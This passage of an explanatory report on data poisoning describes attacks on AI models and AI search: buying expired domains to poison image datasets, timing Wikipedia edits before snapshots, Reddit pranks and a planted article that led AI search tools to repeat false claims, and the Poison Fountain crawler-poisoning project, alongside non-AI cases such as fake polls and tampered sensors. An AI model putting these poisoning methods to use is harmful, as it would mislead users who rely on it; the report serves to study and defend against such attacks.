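| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 million | At least 0.08% | At least 29 | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | At least 0.05% | At least 10 | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | At least 0.10% | At least 5 | No, only a looser check that attackers can fool |
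| Falcon RefinedWeb (2023) | 276 million | At least 0.02% | Not measured | No |

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's addresses that they now owned. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. Their server answered every request for a picture with a "not found" message, so they didn't poison any.

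Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning separately, by swapping pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. They replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025 percent of the total, choosing ones whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 altogether. The model then misclassified a chosen image in 60 percent of attempts. A second attack, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, worked over 90 percent of the time. They never used their access to the live dataset to poison anyone else's model.

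They also looked for earlier attackers by searching two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The only match belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements.

Six datasets afterwards published a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. When turned on, the check discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards many harmless pictures, such as those a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perhaps for this reason, three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes.

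### Editing just before the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' other attack targets Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers usually remove a false edit within minutes, so the attacker has to make it just before the snapshot program copies the article. English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the program copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

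The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought that would be unethical. They used 18 months of its records to measure how long edits lasted before somebody reversed them, and combined this with the errors in their predictions of when the snapshot would be taken. They estimated that at least 6.5 percent of well-timed false edits would get into the snapshot. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2 percent and the highest was 25.3 percent.

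This helps explain the conflicting figures in Hershkovitz's primer. The 6.5 percent is the chance that a single edit succeeds, and it equals the share of Wikipedia that could be poisoned only if someone edits every article once. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would prevent that. For one article, however, 6.5 percent is a low estimate, since the attacker can try again if the first edit is removed.

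Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the flaw. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day hold would catch about 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually reverse, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute hold. They don't report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

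### A president who died of rabies

Search assistants are open to a quicker kind of manipulation. In January 2026, Reddit users founded r/poisonai, a community that posts absurd claims as fact, hoping AI systems will repeat them. It had about 45,000 members by June. Their favourite false story was that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had died of rabies, and other members pretended to mourn him in the comments.

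A website called WKNA49 then published an article in which Vance bit Donald Trump and Trump also died. When the technology site Futurism asked the search engine DuckDuckGo "when did trump die of rabies", its AI feature, Search Assist, answered 7 June 2026. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report.

The wording of the question probably contributed a good deal to the false answer. Few honest pages discuss Trump dying of rabies, so the question leads into a data void. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of the disease. A question about what Trump had done that week would have retrieved mostly real news.

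Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, in *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа* ("AI fooled by social media users 'buries' Trump"), describes WKNA49 as a fake local broadcaster that publishes AI-generated stories and uses screenshots from r/poisonai. If RTVI is right, an automated system turned the joke into what looked like a news story, which DuckDuckGo's AI then quoted.

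DuckDuckGo replied on Reddit that the pranksters had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It fixed the answer and promised updates for similar cases, and Tom's Guide found that the false answer no longer appeared. Tom's Guide dates the WKNA49 article to 7 June and the database dates the incident to 25 June, so the false answer was probably available for less than three weeks. RTVI reports that the Brave browser's AI had earlier repeated a similar falsehood.

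The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist retrieved the false story of Trump's death from the web, although the case is often described as poisoning. The AI-generated summary on the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is titled *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), and Gray (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and writes its answer from them, and in this case it linked to the false article. The quick fix is also consistent with retrieval, but it is weaker evidence because the company could have blocked the question without removing the cause. A better test would be to ask the same language model the same question with search turned off.

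The prank required only its members' time, and they may have spent more than they needed to. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a controlled study in which 13 words of retrieved text were often enough to steer an answer. The posts could still end up in a later model's training data, but a developer can keep them out by excluding the whole community by name.

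### The best hot dog eater in technology journalism

Four months earlier, BBC reporter Thomas Germain had obtained a similar result alone. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes how he got both companies' products to say, after 20 minutes of work, that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he got the idea from a tip about people manipulating AI tools.

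The method was to publish one article on his own website. It ranked technology journalists by their hot dog eating and put Germain first, on the strength of a championship in South Dakota that didn't exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating this within about a day. (Some of these details come from an answer by the chatbot Grok, which a reader posted under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*.)

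Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots had almost certainly retrieved the article rather than been trained on it. A day is far too short for a company to collect a new page, train a large language model on it and release the result. Germain had also chosen a subject with no competing pages, since nobody else had ranked technology journalists in this way.

By 25 February, Grok's answer described the article as deliberately fake. Grok may simply have been retrieving better pages, because the BBC's report and the coverage that followed had filled the data void. Publicity won't help with a false claim that nobody exposes, such as one about a small company's product.

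### Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain want to change what models learn by asking website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to poisoned training data. The technology site The Register reported on the project on 11 January 2026, about a week after it began. According to The Register, a handful of industry insiders started it because they were alarmed by what AI companies are building. Futurism repeats a claim by The Register's source that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) also describes the founders as people directly involved in developing AI.

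One objection is that the project, if it worked, would harm bystanders. The first people to encounter the errors would be students, patients and programmers who rely on chatbots, most of whom had no part in the decisions the organisers object to. Large companies can also afford to filter their data, so small teams and university researchers might be harmed most.

It also might not work. A commenter in the forum discussion *Poison Fountain* argued that many recent improvements in AI come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and from better use of computing power when a model answers. Poisoned web pages would affect neither. Developers still need new web text for models to know about recent events, but they can block links to poisoned pages once they identify them.

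The organisers' aim also makes their task harder, because general damage, unlike a backdoor, seems to depend on the share of the training data that is false. To make a model worse at everything, the project would have to supply a noticeable fraction of the text companies train on, and keep supplying more as the companies collect more.

The January reports describe a plan and a method, but they appeared too early for anyone to have measured an effect on a newly trained model. Researchers could look for one by planting an invented fact that appears only in the project's text, then testing later models for it with search turned off. If a model could state the fact, the fact must have come from its training data. That would show only that the text had passed the filters. To measure damage, researchers would have to train a second model without the text for comparison.

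## Recorded cases of false reports, planted documents and tampered sensors

Simon Weckert and the Reddit pranksters were open about what they had done, but in most recorded cases of falsified data, the culprit is unknown or denies responsibility. Investigators have to work backwards from a sudden fall in prices, a false virus warning or an odd temperature.

### A false tweet and a fall in share prices

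On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the AP and the White House denied the report. Given the timing, the tweet almost certainly caused the fall. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

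It's less clear how much of the fall was due to automated trading. Some trading programs scan the news for words such as "explosion" and sell within a fraction of a second, and the speed of the fall fits that explanation. But other programs sell whenever a price drops below a set level, and those that normally offer to buy shares often withdraw when prices move sharply. Both kinds respond to prices, not news, so a few people selling because of the headline could have set them off. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need records of which programs traded first and what data they had received, which a price chart doesn't show.

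The tweet was input manipulation for any program that did read it. Unlike the altered tweets in Xie and colleagues' experiment, it moved real prices. A model later trained on that day's records would correctly learn that share prices fall after a report of explosions at the White House, even though the report was false.

### Harmless files reported as viruses

In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (2015), Reuters reported that two unnamed former employees of Kaspersky Lab had accused the company of secretly tricking rival antivirus products into treating harmless files as dangerous. Kaspersky denied this and said it had been a target of similar attacks itself.

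Antivirus companies share suspicious files and often consider each other's verdicts. According to the former employees, Kaspersky added malicious code to a harmless file that many computers need, then submitted the altered file anonymously to a service that passes files on to antivirus companies. If a rival's system based a detection rule on the parts that the altered file shared with the original, the rival's product would also flag the clean file on customers' computers.

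This would be data poisoning if the rival's system automatically derived its rules from the submitted files, since deleting the false file wouldn't remove the rule derived from it.

Executives at Microsoft and two other antivirus companies told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to cause such false alarms. In 2010, Kaspersky openly ran an experiment in which it labelled ten harmless files as malicious. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. The experiment showed that false labels could spread between companies, but not that Kaspersky later exploited this in secret. That accusation depends on the accounts of the two former employees.

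### How much Tay learned

Microsoft withdrew Tay, one of Hershkovitz's four cases, within a day of releasing it in March 2016. Tay made some of its worst posts when users typed "repeat after me" and dictated the text, which it could copy without learning from it. Tay also produced offensive replies that nobody had dictated, which are harder to explain. It may have learned from that day's conversations, drawn on earlier messages in the same exchange, or already picked up the phrases from the public text Microsoft used to build it.

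Microsoft could have tested whether the day's conversations had changed the model itself by deleting the stored conversations and comparing Tay with a copy saved before the release. If Tay was still abusive and the copy wasn't, the conversations must have changed the model.

### False pages among genuine ones

A false document can be more believable when it is leaked among genuine ones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented a case in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). Hackers stole emails from David Satter, an American journalist who writes about Russia. CyberBerkut, a pro-Russian group, then published some of them. Someone had first altered one document to make it seem that Satter was paying Russian journalists and activists for articles critical of their government.

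Citizen Lab established this by comparing the published version with the original, which Satter still had. The researchers found links to earlier Russian operations, but no conclusive proof that a particular government had ordered this one.

Suppose a leak contains 200 documents, one of them altered, and a reporter checks ten at random with the people who wrote them. There is a 95 percent chance that all ten are genuine. The reporter may then reasonably trust the whole collection, even though the check had little chance of catching the altered document. This form of data camouflage works best when nearly everything in the leak is true.

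People who expect to be hacked can plant false material for the intruders to find. In May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, hackers published a large collection of emails and files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign said that it mixed genuine documents with fakes. Its digital director, Mounir Mahjoubi, also said that his team had created false accounts with false content to waste intruders' time. It is not known how much time the hackers lost. The campaign also had a motive for saying that the leak contained fakes, because readers who believed this might doubt any embarrassing documents that were genuine.

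The computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian and his colleagues have automated making such decoys. Their program, WE-FORGE, picks out the terms that matter most to the meaning of a real technical document. It finds replacements using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Each replacement must be close enough to the original term to look plausible but different enough to make the document wrong. By varying the replacements, the program can make many fakes from one original. In tests with altered patents in chemistry and computer science, readers who knew the subject had difficulty telling which versions were real.

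If a company stores 99 fakes with each genuine design, a thief who can identify the genuine one only by testing will need about 50 tests on average. If the thief instead trains a model on all 100 versions, 99 percent of the training data will be false, so decoys can also poison a thief's model. But the company's engineers need a reliable way to identify the genuine version, and an intruder who discovers that method can ignore the decoys.

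Satter's altered document and the Macron leak targeted human readers, and neither case is evidence that a fake leak changed a predictive model. Invented opinion polls are closer to such evidence, because election forecasters put them into their models and could later remove them.

### Invented polls in election forecasts

A firm calling itself Wedgewood Polls began publishing surveys of the US midterm elections in June 2026. On 20 October, it admitted that all but one were fake, according to *Pollster Cited By NY Times, Other Outlets Admits It’s Fake* (Stieber, 2026). The exception was a Nebraska poll, which Wedgewood said it had conducted as a baseline for comparison with the fake ones.

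A poll-based forecast estimates each candidate's support from published polls and updates the estimate as new ones arrive. The false polls therefore affected it much as the false crossing times affected the average for the bridge. Other parts of such a model, such as how far polls usually miss the result, come mainly from past elections, which Wedgewood couldn't change. Rerunning the model without the false polls amounts to retraining it, which takes little time with so few records. It also lets forecasters compare the forecasts made with and without the false data, a comparison that most real cases lack.

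| Forecaster | What changed after it removed the Wedgewood polls | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Desk HQ | No change in projected seats or in either party's chance of controlling the House or Senate | Stieber |
| The Economist | Small shifts in a handful of races; Democrats' chance of winning Mississippi's Senate seat fell from 7.1 to 5.5 percent | Blaze News |
| Nate Silver | Democrat Abdul El-Sayed's lead in Michigan's Senate race fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points | The Western Journal |

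Blaze News' *DON'T TRUST THE POLLS* (2026) quotes The Economist's figures, which are the clearest evidence here of false data changing a working predictive model. Silver's figures are less clear because he added a new poll that was less favourable to El-Sayed at the same time, as he says in the post that The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026) reproduces.

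Mississippi was probably vulnerable because few others polled there. According to Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls*, Wedgewood's seemed to be the only independent polling of the Senate race, and the only polling of any kind since August. Silver found that Wedgewood's numbers were only about one point better for Democrats than the consensus. An error of that size hardly matters among many genuine polls, but a false poll can largely determine the estimate when there are no other recent ones.

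Staying that close to the consensus helped Wedgewood's polls avoid suspicion, whether or not Wedgewood intended it. There were more warning signs in the primaries. Blaze News quotes the broadcaster Steve Deace, who pointed out that Wedgewood had missed the winner's result in Louisiana's Republican Senate primary by 18 points. Real pollsters sometimes miss badly too, which may be why the forecasters kept using its polls.

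Several of them had vetted the firm. PTI's *Fake Poll On US Midterm Elections Spooks Media Houses, Politicians* (2026) reports that the New York Times listed 15 Wedgewood polls after the firm answered detailed questions about its identity, methods and funding. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne reviewed Wedgewood's methods and confirmed that one of the two people named as running the firm had worked in polling, according to a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Too Lefty Not to Check* (2026). On 15 October, Wedgewood sent FiftyPlusOne raw survey data that turned out to be fraudulent.

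Two months earlier, the same organisations had excluded polls by another invented firm, Median Strategies. According to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, Median hadn't properly explained how it conducted its polls and didn't answer questions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the leading US professional body for pollsters, said that some online aggregators, a candidate and at least one news outlet had shared the polls, but didn't name them (AAPOR, 2026). Asking for documents stopped Median because it hadn't prepared any, whereas Wedgewood had documents ready.

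PTI reports that Wedgewood's Mississippi surveys made FiftyPlusOne suspicious, so it eventually checked the data by running its own survey on the platform Wedgewood said it had used. The results confirmed its suspicion. Wedgewood published its confession after FiftyPlusOne asked for comment on the findings, which makes it harder to believe that Wedgewood had planned to reveal the experiment itself.

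Even this check would miss real polls that are published selectively. A campaign can raise its candidate's polling average by releasing only its best results. *Suspending two pollsters*, by the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne, describes its investigation of a tip that a firm had published a campaign's private polls without saying that the candidate had paid for them.

The polls may have affected people more than the models, which forecasters could rerun within a day. Mallory McMorrow, who withdrew from Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, said that a Wedgewood poll in June had shown her in single digits, contrary to her campaign's own polling. Donations then dried up, and reporters kept calling to ask whether she would drop out. PTI writes that the polls forced her to withdraw. Her account makes it plausible that they contributed, but it can't show whether she would have stayed in the race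 without them.

### Ships that were somewhere else

Sensors and tracking systems can introduce false data without anyone writing a report. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and public websites map the signals. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, and its messages carry no proof of who sent them.

In June 2021, ship-tracking sites falsely showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. A few days later, Defender did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. Someone who believed the earlier track might have seen the real voyage as a second provocation.

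Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then looked for similar tracks. He compared reported positions with satellite images and identified about 100 warships with false tracks. The images are strong evidence that the positions were false, but they don't show who sent them or why. Programs that predict arrival times or look for illegal fishing are also trained on AIS records, so false tracks could poison them. Bergman's comparison didn't test whether the tracks had affected any model.

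### Heating a thermometer

Prediction markets give people a direct financial reason to falsify a measurement. Traders on Polymarket can bet on the highest temperature in Paris on a given day, and until April 2026 Polymarket settled these bets using readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport.

On the evening of 6 April, the station's temperature reading suddenly rose by 4°C. On 15 April, after the afternoon had reached 18.8°C and the air had begun to cool, the reading jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity dropped sharply at around the same time. Each spike set the day's recorded high. The two days' contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume for Paris that month.

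Reports differ on the winnings. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) says that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another bet paid $20,000 on the second. *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* ("the most improbable scam of 2026"; Clubic, 2026) puts the first day's winnings at $16,500.

The case for tampering is fairly strong. Clubic quotes meteorologist Paul Marquis as saying that other stations recorded nothing similar on 6 April. The French weather agency Météo-France inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. Anyone could have reached the sensor, which stood beside a public road behind a one-metre fence, and there was no camera. The most popular explanation, that someone used a hairdryer, is speculation. Clubic reported in late April that police had made no arrests.

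The bet was easy to manipulate partly because it depended on the maximum temperature, which a single false reading could change. On 6 April, the temperature rose for 12 minutes and fell back five minutes later. Even if the reading had been 4°C too high for all 17 minutes, the day's average would have risen by less than 0.05°C, and the median would hardly have changed. If the bet had used the median of the highest temperatures at five stations, a cheat would have had to tamper with three of them to choose the result freely.

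Polymarket instead switched to another single station, at Le Bourget Airport. Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but that order isn't evidence about what happened at the sensor.

The false readings changed the result used to settle the market's bets, not a forecast. But if a developer later trained a weather model on the station's uncorrected record, those readings would become false labels. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings, so the tampering could have affected more than the betting market.

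### An advance that vanished from a map

By mid-November 2025, Polymarket also had nearly 100 active bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). One was on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by the middle of that month. Polymarket settled it using a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington.

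Shortly before a Polymarket bet on the war in Ukraine was settled on 15 November, a map of the front line showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine’s frontline maps point to Polymarket’s war betting* reports that the advance disappeared from the map after the bet paid out. Traders had bet $1.3 million in total, according to investingLive's *Event markets are begging to be gamed* (2025), and the correction didn't reverse the payout.

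Kyiv Post's *A War Turned Into a Global Casino* quotes ISW's confirmation that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit". The timing is the main evidence connecting the edit to the bet, but accounts of it differ. 404 Media puts the edit just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, whereas ISW said it happened overnight into 16 November, according to NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025).

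Responsible Statecraft describes the edit as an apparent intervention by an ISW staff member and notes that ISW's statement of 17 November didn't mention gambling. investingLive reports that ISW later removed a researcher from its staff page. The removal suggests that ISW had identified someone, but it isn't a public finding that this person made the edit or profited from it. If a staff member was responsible, the case differs from most of the attacks described so far because the person already had permission to change the data.

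The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) said that the edit didn't affect its assessments. There is no sign that anyone trained a model on the false advance, which was on the map for less than a day. ISW now puts a notice on the map while its team is updating it. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* asks readers to treat the map as its official assessment only after ISW posts a second notice that the day's changes are final. A betting site that waited for the second notice would be safer from a temporary edit, but not from one that was still on the map at the end of the day.

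### Cases that nobody reports

These cases aren't a fair sample of attempts to falsify data, because an attempt usually makes the news only if it has an effect and somebody notices. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

The recorded cases probably also make attackers look clumsier than they are. Weather enthusiasts noticed a jump of 5°C in 12 minutes. On a day when the true maximum was just below the next whole degree, a rise of a few tenths might have won a similar bet undetected. Wedgewood's polls attracted suspicion in Mississippi, where hardly anyone else was polling. If it had published only in races with many other polls and copied the consensus, FiftyPlusOne might never have paid for a survey to check it, although such polls would also have changed the forecasts very little.

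Motives are even harder to establish. When Median's polls turned out to be fake, many people suspected an attempt to manipulate betting markets. But two unnamed people quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) said that Kalshi, another prediction market, had found no bets by the firm's 21-year-old creator on the races he had invented polls for. He said he had placed none anywhere. Polymarket was still checking its overseas platform, where people can trade anonymously. In the Wedgewood case, Talking Points Memo tentatively suggested a political motive, betting or both.

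A large win doesn't prove cheating. In a market with a separate bet for each temperature, somebody usually holds the winning one, and an unlikely result pays well because few people expected it. The evidence would be stronger if the winner had bought shortly before the spike, had rarely bet on Paris before, and had done the same on both days. Investigators would still need to connect the account to a person, and that person to the sensor.

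## Bot traffic and what it does to measurements

The false polls and temperature readings probably came from people who wanted a particular result. Websites also collect misleading records that nobody meant to create, because software generates much of the traffic they log.

### How much traffic is automated

Thales (2026), which owns the web-security firm Imperva, found that bots generated 53 percent of the web traffic it observed in 2025. It attributed 40 percent of that traffic to bad bots, which do things like break into accounts or copy prices, and 13 percent to harmless automation. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) reports that bots generated 51 percent of traffic the year before.

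Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, gets a lower figure. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that bots made 35.5 percent of the requests Cloudflare counted in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1 percent a year earlier. TechnologyChecker explains the gap by noting that Imperva counts traffic on the applications it defends, where bots concentrate. A ticket shop plagued by bots, for example, is more likely to pay for protection than a site that attracts few. Both companies sell protection against bots, so a commercial motive alone can't explain the difference.

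The measured share of bot traffic also depends on which requests one counts. When a person opens a web page, the browser requests the page's text (the HTML) and then perhaps thirty pictures, scripts and style files. A crawler that collects only the text makes a single request. Bots therefore make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests.

| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Automated share |
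|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Traffic on the applications that Imperva defends | 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | All requests to its customers' sites | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for web pages only | Week to 5 June 2026 | 57.4% |

The last figure comes from PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*. Cloudflare's figure for all requests in the same quarter was 33.2 percent. The two figures are consistent if a human page view causes two to three times as many requests as a bot's.

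PPC Land says bots overtook people in June 2026, a year earlier than Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted. But VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* reports that bots unconnected with AI already made more page requests than people at the start of 2025. PPC Land also gives training crawlers 50.6 percent "of the total" and search crawlers 10.7 percent. These add up to 61.3 percent, more than the 57.4 percent for all bots, so they are presumably shares of crawler traffic, not of all page requests.

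One crawler can make millions of requests, so these figures don't show that half of a site's visitors are bots. Many analytics programs count a visit only if the browser runs a script on the page, which simple bots don't do, so a shop's visitor count may contain far fewer bots than its server log.

### Crawlers and agents

Google's crawler alone made 4.5 percent of page requests in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*. The crawler isn't designed to mislead anyone and identifies itself, so a website can easily leave it out of its counts. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* describes a list of "verified" bots, which the company approves by hand if they behave well and follow its guidelines.

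AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on the web for a user, are harder to classify. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that Thales now treats them as a third category beside good and bad bots, partly because legitimate and malicious automation use the same channels. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes data from the security company HUMAN Security showing that AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Crawlers collecting training data made up 68 percent of that traffic, while agents remained a tiny share of all traffic.

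Shopping agents could make shop statistics hard to interpret. Suppose someone who used to look at three shops before buying a kettle now sends an agent that looks at thirty. Together, the shops now record one sale in thirty visits instead of one in three, although demand for kettles hasn't changed. If they discard the agent's visits as bot traffic, they also discard a real sale.

### A sales rate that falls while sales stay the same

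Suppose 10,000 people visit an online shop and 3 percent of them buy something, making 300 sales. If 5,000 bots also visit and buy nothing, the shop records 300 sales from 15,000 visits, a rate of 2 percent. In general, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of visits that come from people, here two thirds.

The owner can see from the bank account that sales haven't changed. It's harder to notice the error in an A/B test, in which a site shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the more successful one. Suppose the versions are equally good, and each has 10,000 human visitors and 300 sales. If 2,000 bots visit only version B, its measured sales rate falls from 3.0 to 2.5 percent. With two equally good pages and no bots, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one test in forty. Most analysts would therefore conclude that A is better, and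 running the test longer would make this false result look more certain.

Random assignment normally divides bots between the versions. With 1,000 bots on each, both rates would be 2.7 percent and the comparison would still be fair. The error arises when bots are sent to only one version, for example because crawlers keep following a link to it from another site.

A forecasting model can learn this kind of error. Suppose the shop trains a simple model that predicts a day's sales by multiplying the visits so far by the average sales per visit in past logs. True sales are 300 in every case below.

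| Logs used for training | Prediction with no bots today (10,000 visits) | Prediction with 5,000 bots today (15,000 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| People only, so the model learns 3% | 300 | 450 |
| One third bots, so the model learns 2% | 200 | 300 |

The forecast of 450 results from input manipulation, whether or not anyone intended it, because the model has learned the right rate and only today's count is wrong. The forecast of 200 results from a learned error, which remains even after the shop removes every bot from today's log. If the training data and current data contain the same share of bots, the errors cancel and the forecast is correct. A shop that installs a bot filter can therefore make its forecasts worse until it retrains the model on filtered logs.

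Bots also distort rankings less when they spread their visits evenly. If the shop sells 100 products with 100 human visits each, and the 5,000 bot visits are split equally among them, every product has 150 visits and the ranking doesn't change. If all the bot visits go to one product, it has 5,100 visits, 51 times its human traffic, and a model that orders stock by popularity will overstock it.

Real bot traffic is somewhat concentrated, at least geographically. PPC Land reports that Hesse leads Germany's regions in bot traffic with 46.1 percent, and North Holland leads the Netherlands with 55.9 percent. Both have many data centres. Hesse has less than a tenth of Germany's population, so a company that takes visits as a sign of demand might mistake bots for customers and open a shop in Frankfurt.

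### Advertisements that nobody watched

Advertisers often pay each time someone sees or clicks an ad, so a website owner can earn money by sending bots to the site. US prosecutors described one of the largest cases, known as Methbot, in a 2018 indictment. The operators rented more than 1,900 servers and faked pages from more than 5,000 websites. Their software moved a fake mouse, scrolled, stopped videos halfway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. They registered over 650,000 internet addresses to make the servers look like home computers. In 2021, a court sentenced the group's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to ten years in prison.

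The prosecutors put the advertisers' losses at more than $7 million over about two years. White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot in 2016 and later became HUMAN Security, had estimated $3 million to $5 million a day, which over two years would be hundreds of times the prosecutors' figure. White Ops had multiplied the number of advertisements it thought the bots were watching by a typical price, while the prosecutors needed evidence of actual payments. The true loss may lie between the two.

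### Songs that nobody heard

On 6 October 2026, a US court sentenced Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, to 18 months in prison for using bots to play his own songs. He had pleaded guilty in March to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He must also forfeit $8,091,843.64. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months and his lawyers for probation, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* This was the first such criminal case in the United States. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports that a man in Denmark received 18 months in 2024 for bot streams of 689 tracks.

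The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes Smith's calculation from October 2017. He had 1,040 bot accounts, each of which could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams in total. At half a cent per stream, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He later had as many as 10,000 accounts.

Streaming services usually divide a fixed share of their revenue among rights holders in proportion to streams. If the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, each stream earns 0.5 cents. If bots add 2 million streams, the rate falls to 0.495 cents. The bots' owner takes about $9,900, and an artist who would have received $50 gets $49.50. Smith's lawyers argued that the harm per artist was negligible, while the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that he had diluted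 the value of every legitimate stream. Both claims can be true, because the loss is divided among so many artists that no single one is likely to notice it.

Smith also disguised his streams by spreading them across many songs, since a sudden rise in one song's streams would have looked suspicious. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", he wrote in 2018. An AI music company supplied hundreds of thousands of songs, and he gave them randomly generated titles and artist names. A billion streams across tens of thousands of songs would average tens of thousands per song, not "a couple" as stated in the indictment. Over several years, though, that may be only a few dozen a day, which wouldn't stand out.

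A fee for each account deters a Sybil attacker only if it exceeds what the account can earn. Subscription fees didn't stop Smith. He estimated that an account playing 636 songs a day would earn about $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs, and he used family plans to lower the cost per account. According to the indictment, he spent $1.3 million of the proceeds on debit cards for the accounts.

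Prosecutors compared Smith's streams from YouTube Music family plans with Taylor Swift's. In April 2023, his songs had 80.9 million of these streams, while her entire catalogue had 9.3 million. Smith had concentrated his accounts in family plans, so the comparison doesn't show how he compared with Swift overall. Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* (2026) wrongly presents it in its subheading as a comparison of all YouTube Music streams.

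A fixed formula determined the payments, so the fraud could succeed without affecting any model. But streaming services also train recommenders on what people play, so Smith's streams could have poisoned those models too. The criminal case didn't depend on whether they had.

### Reviews by real buyers

Sellers can get fake reviews without bots. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product on Amazon, gave it five stars and then received a refund from the seller, so Amazon saw a real purchase by a real person.

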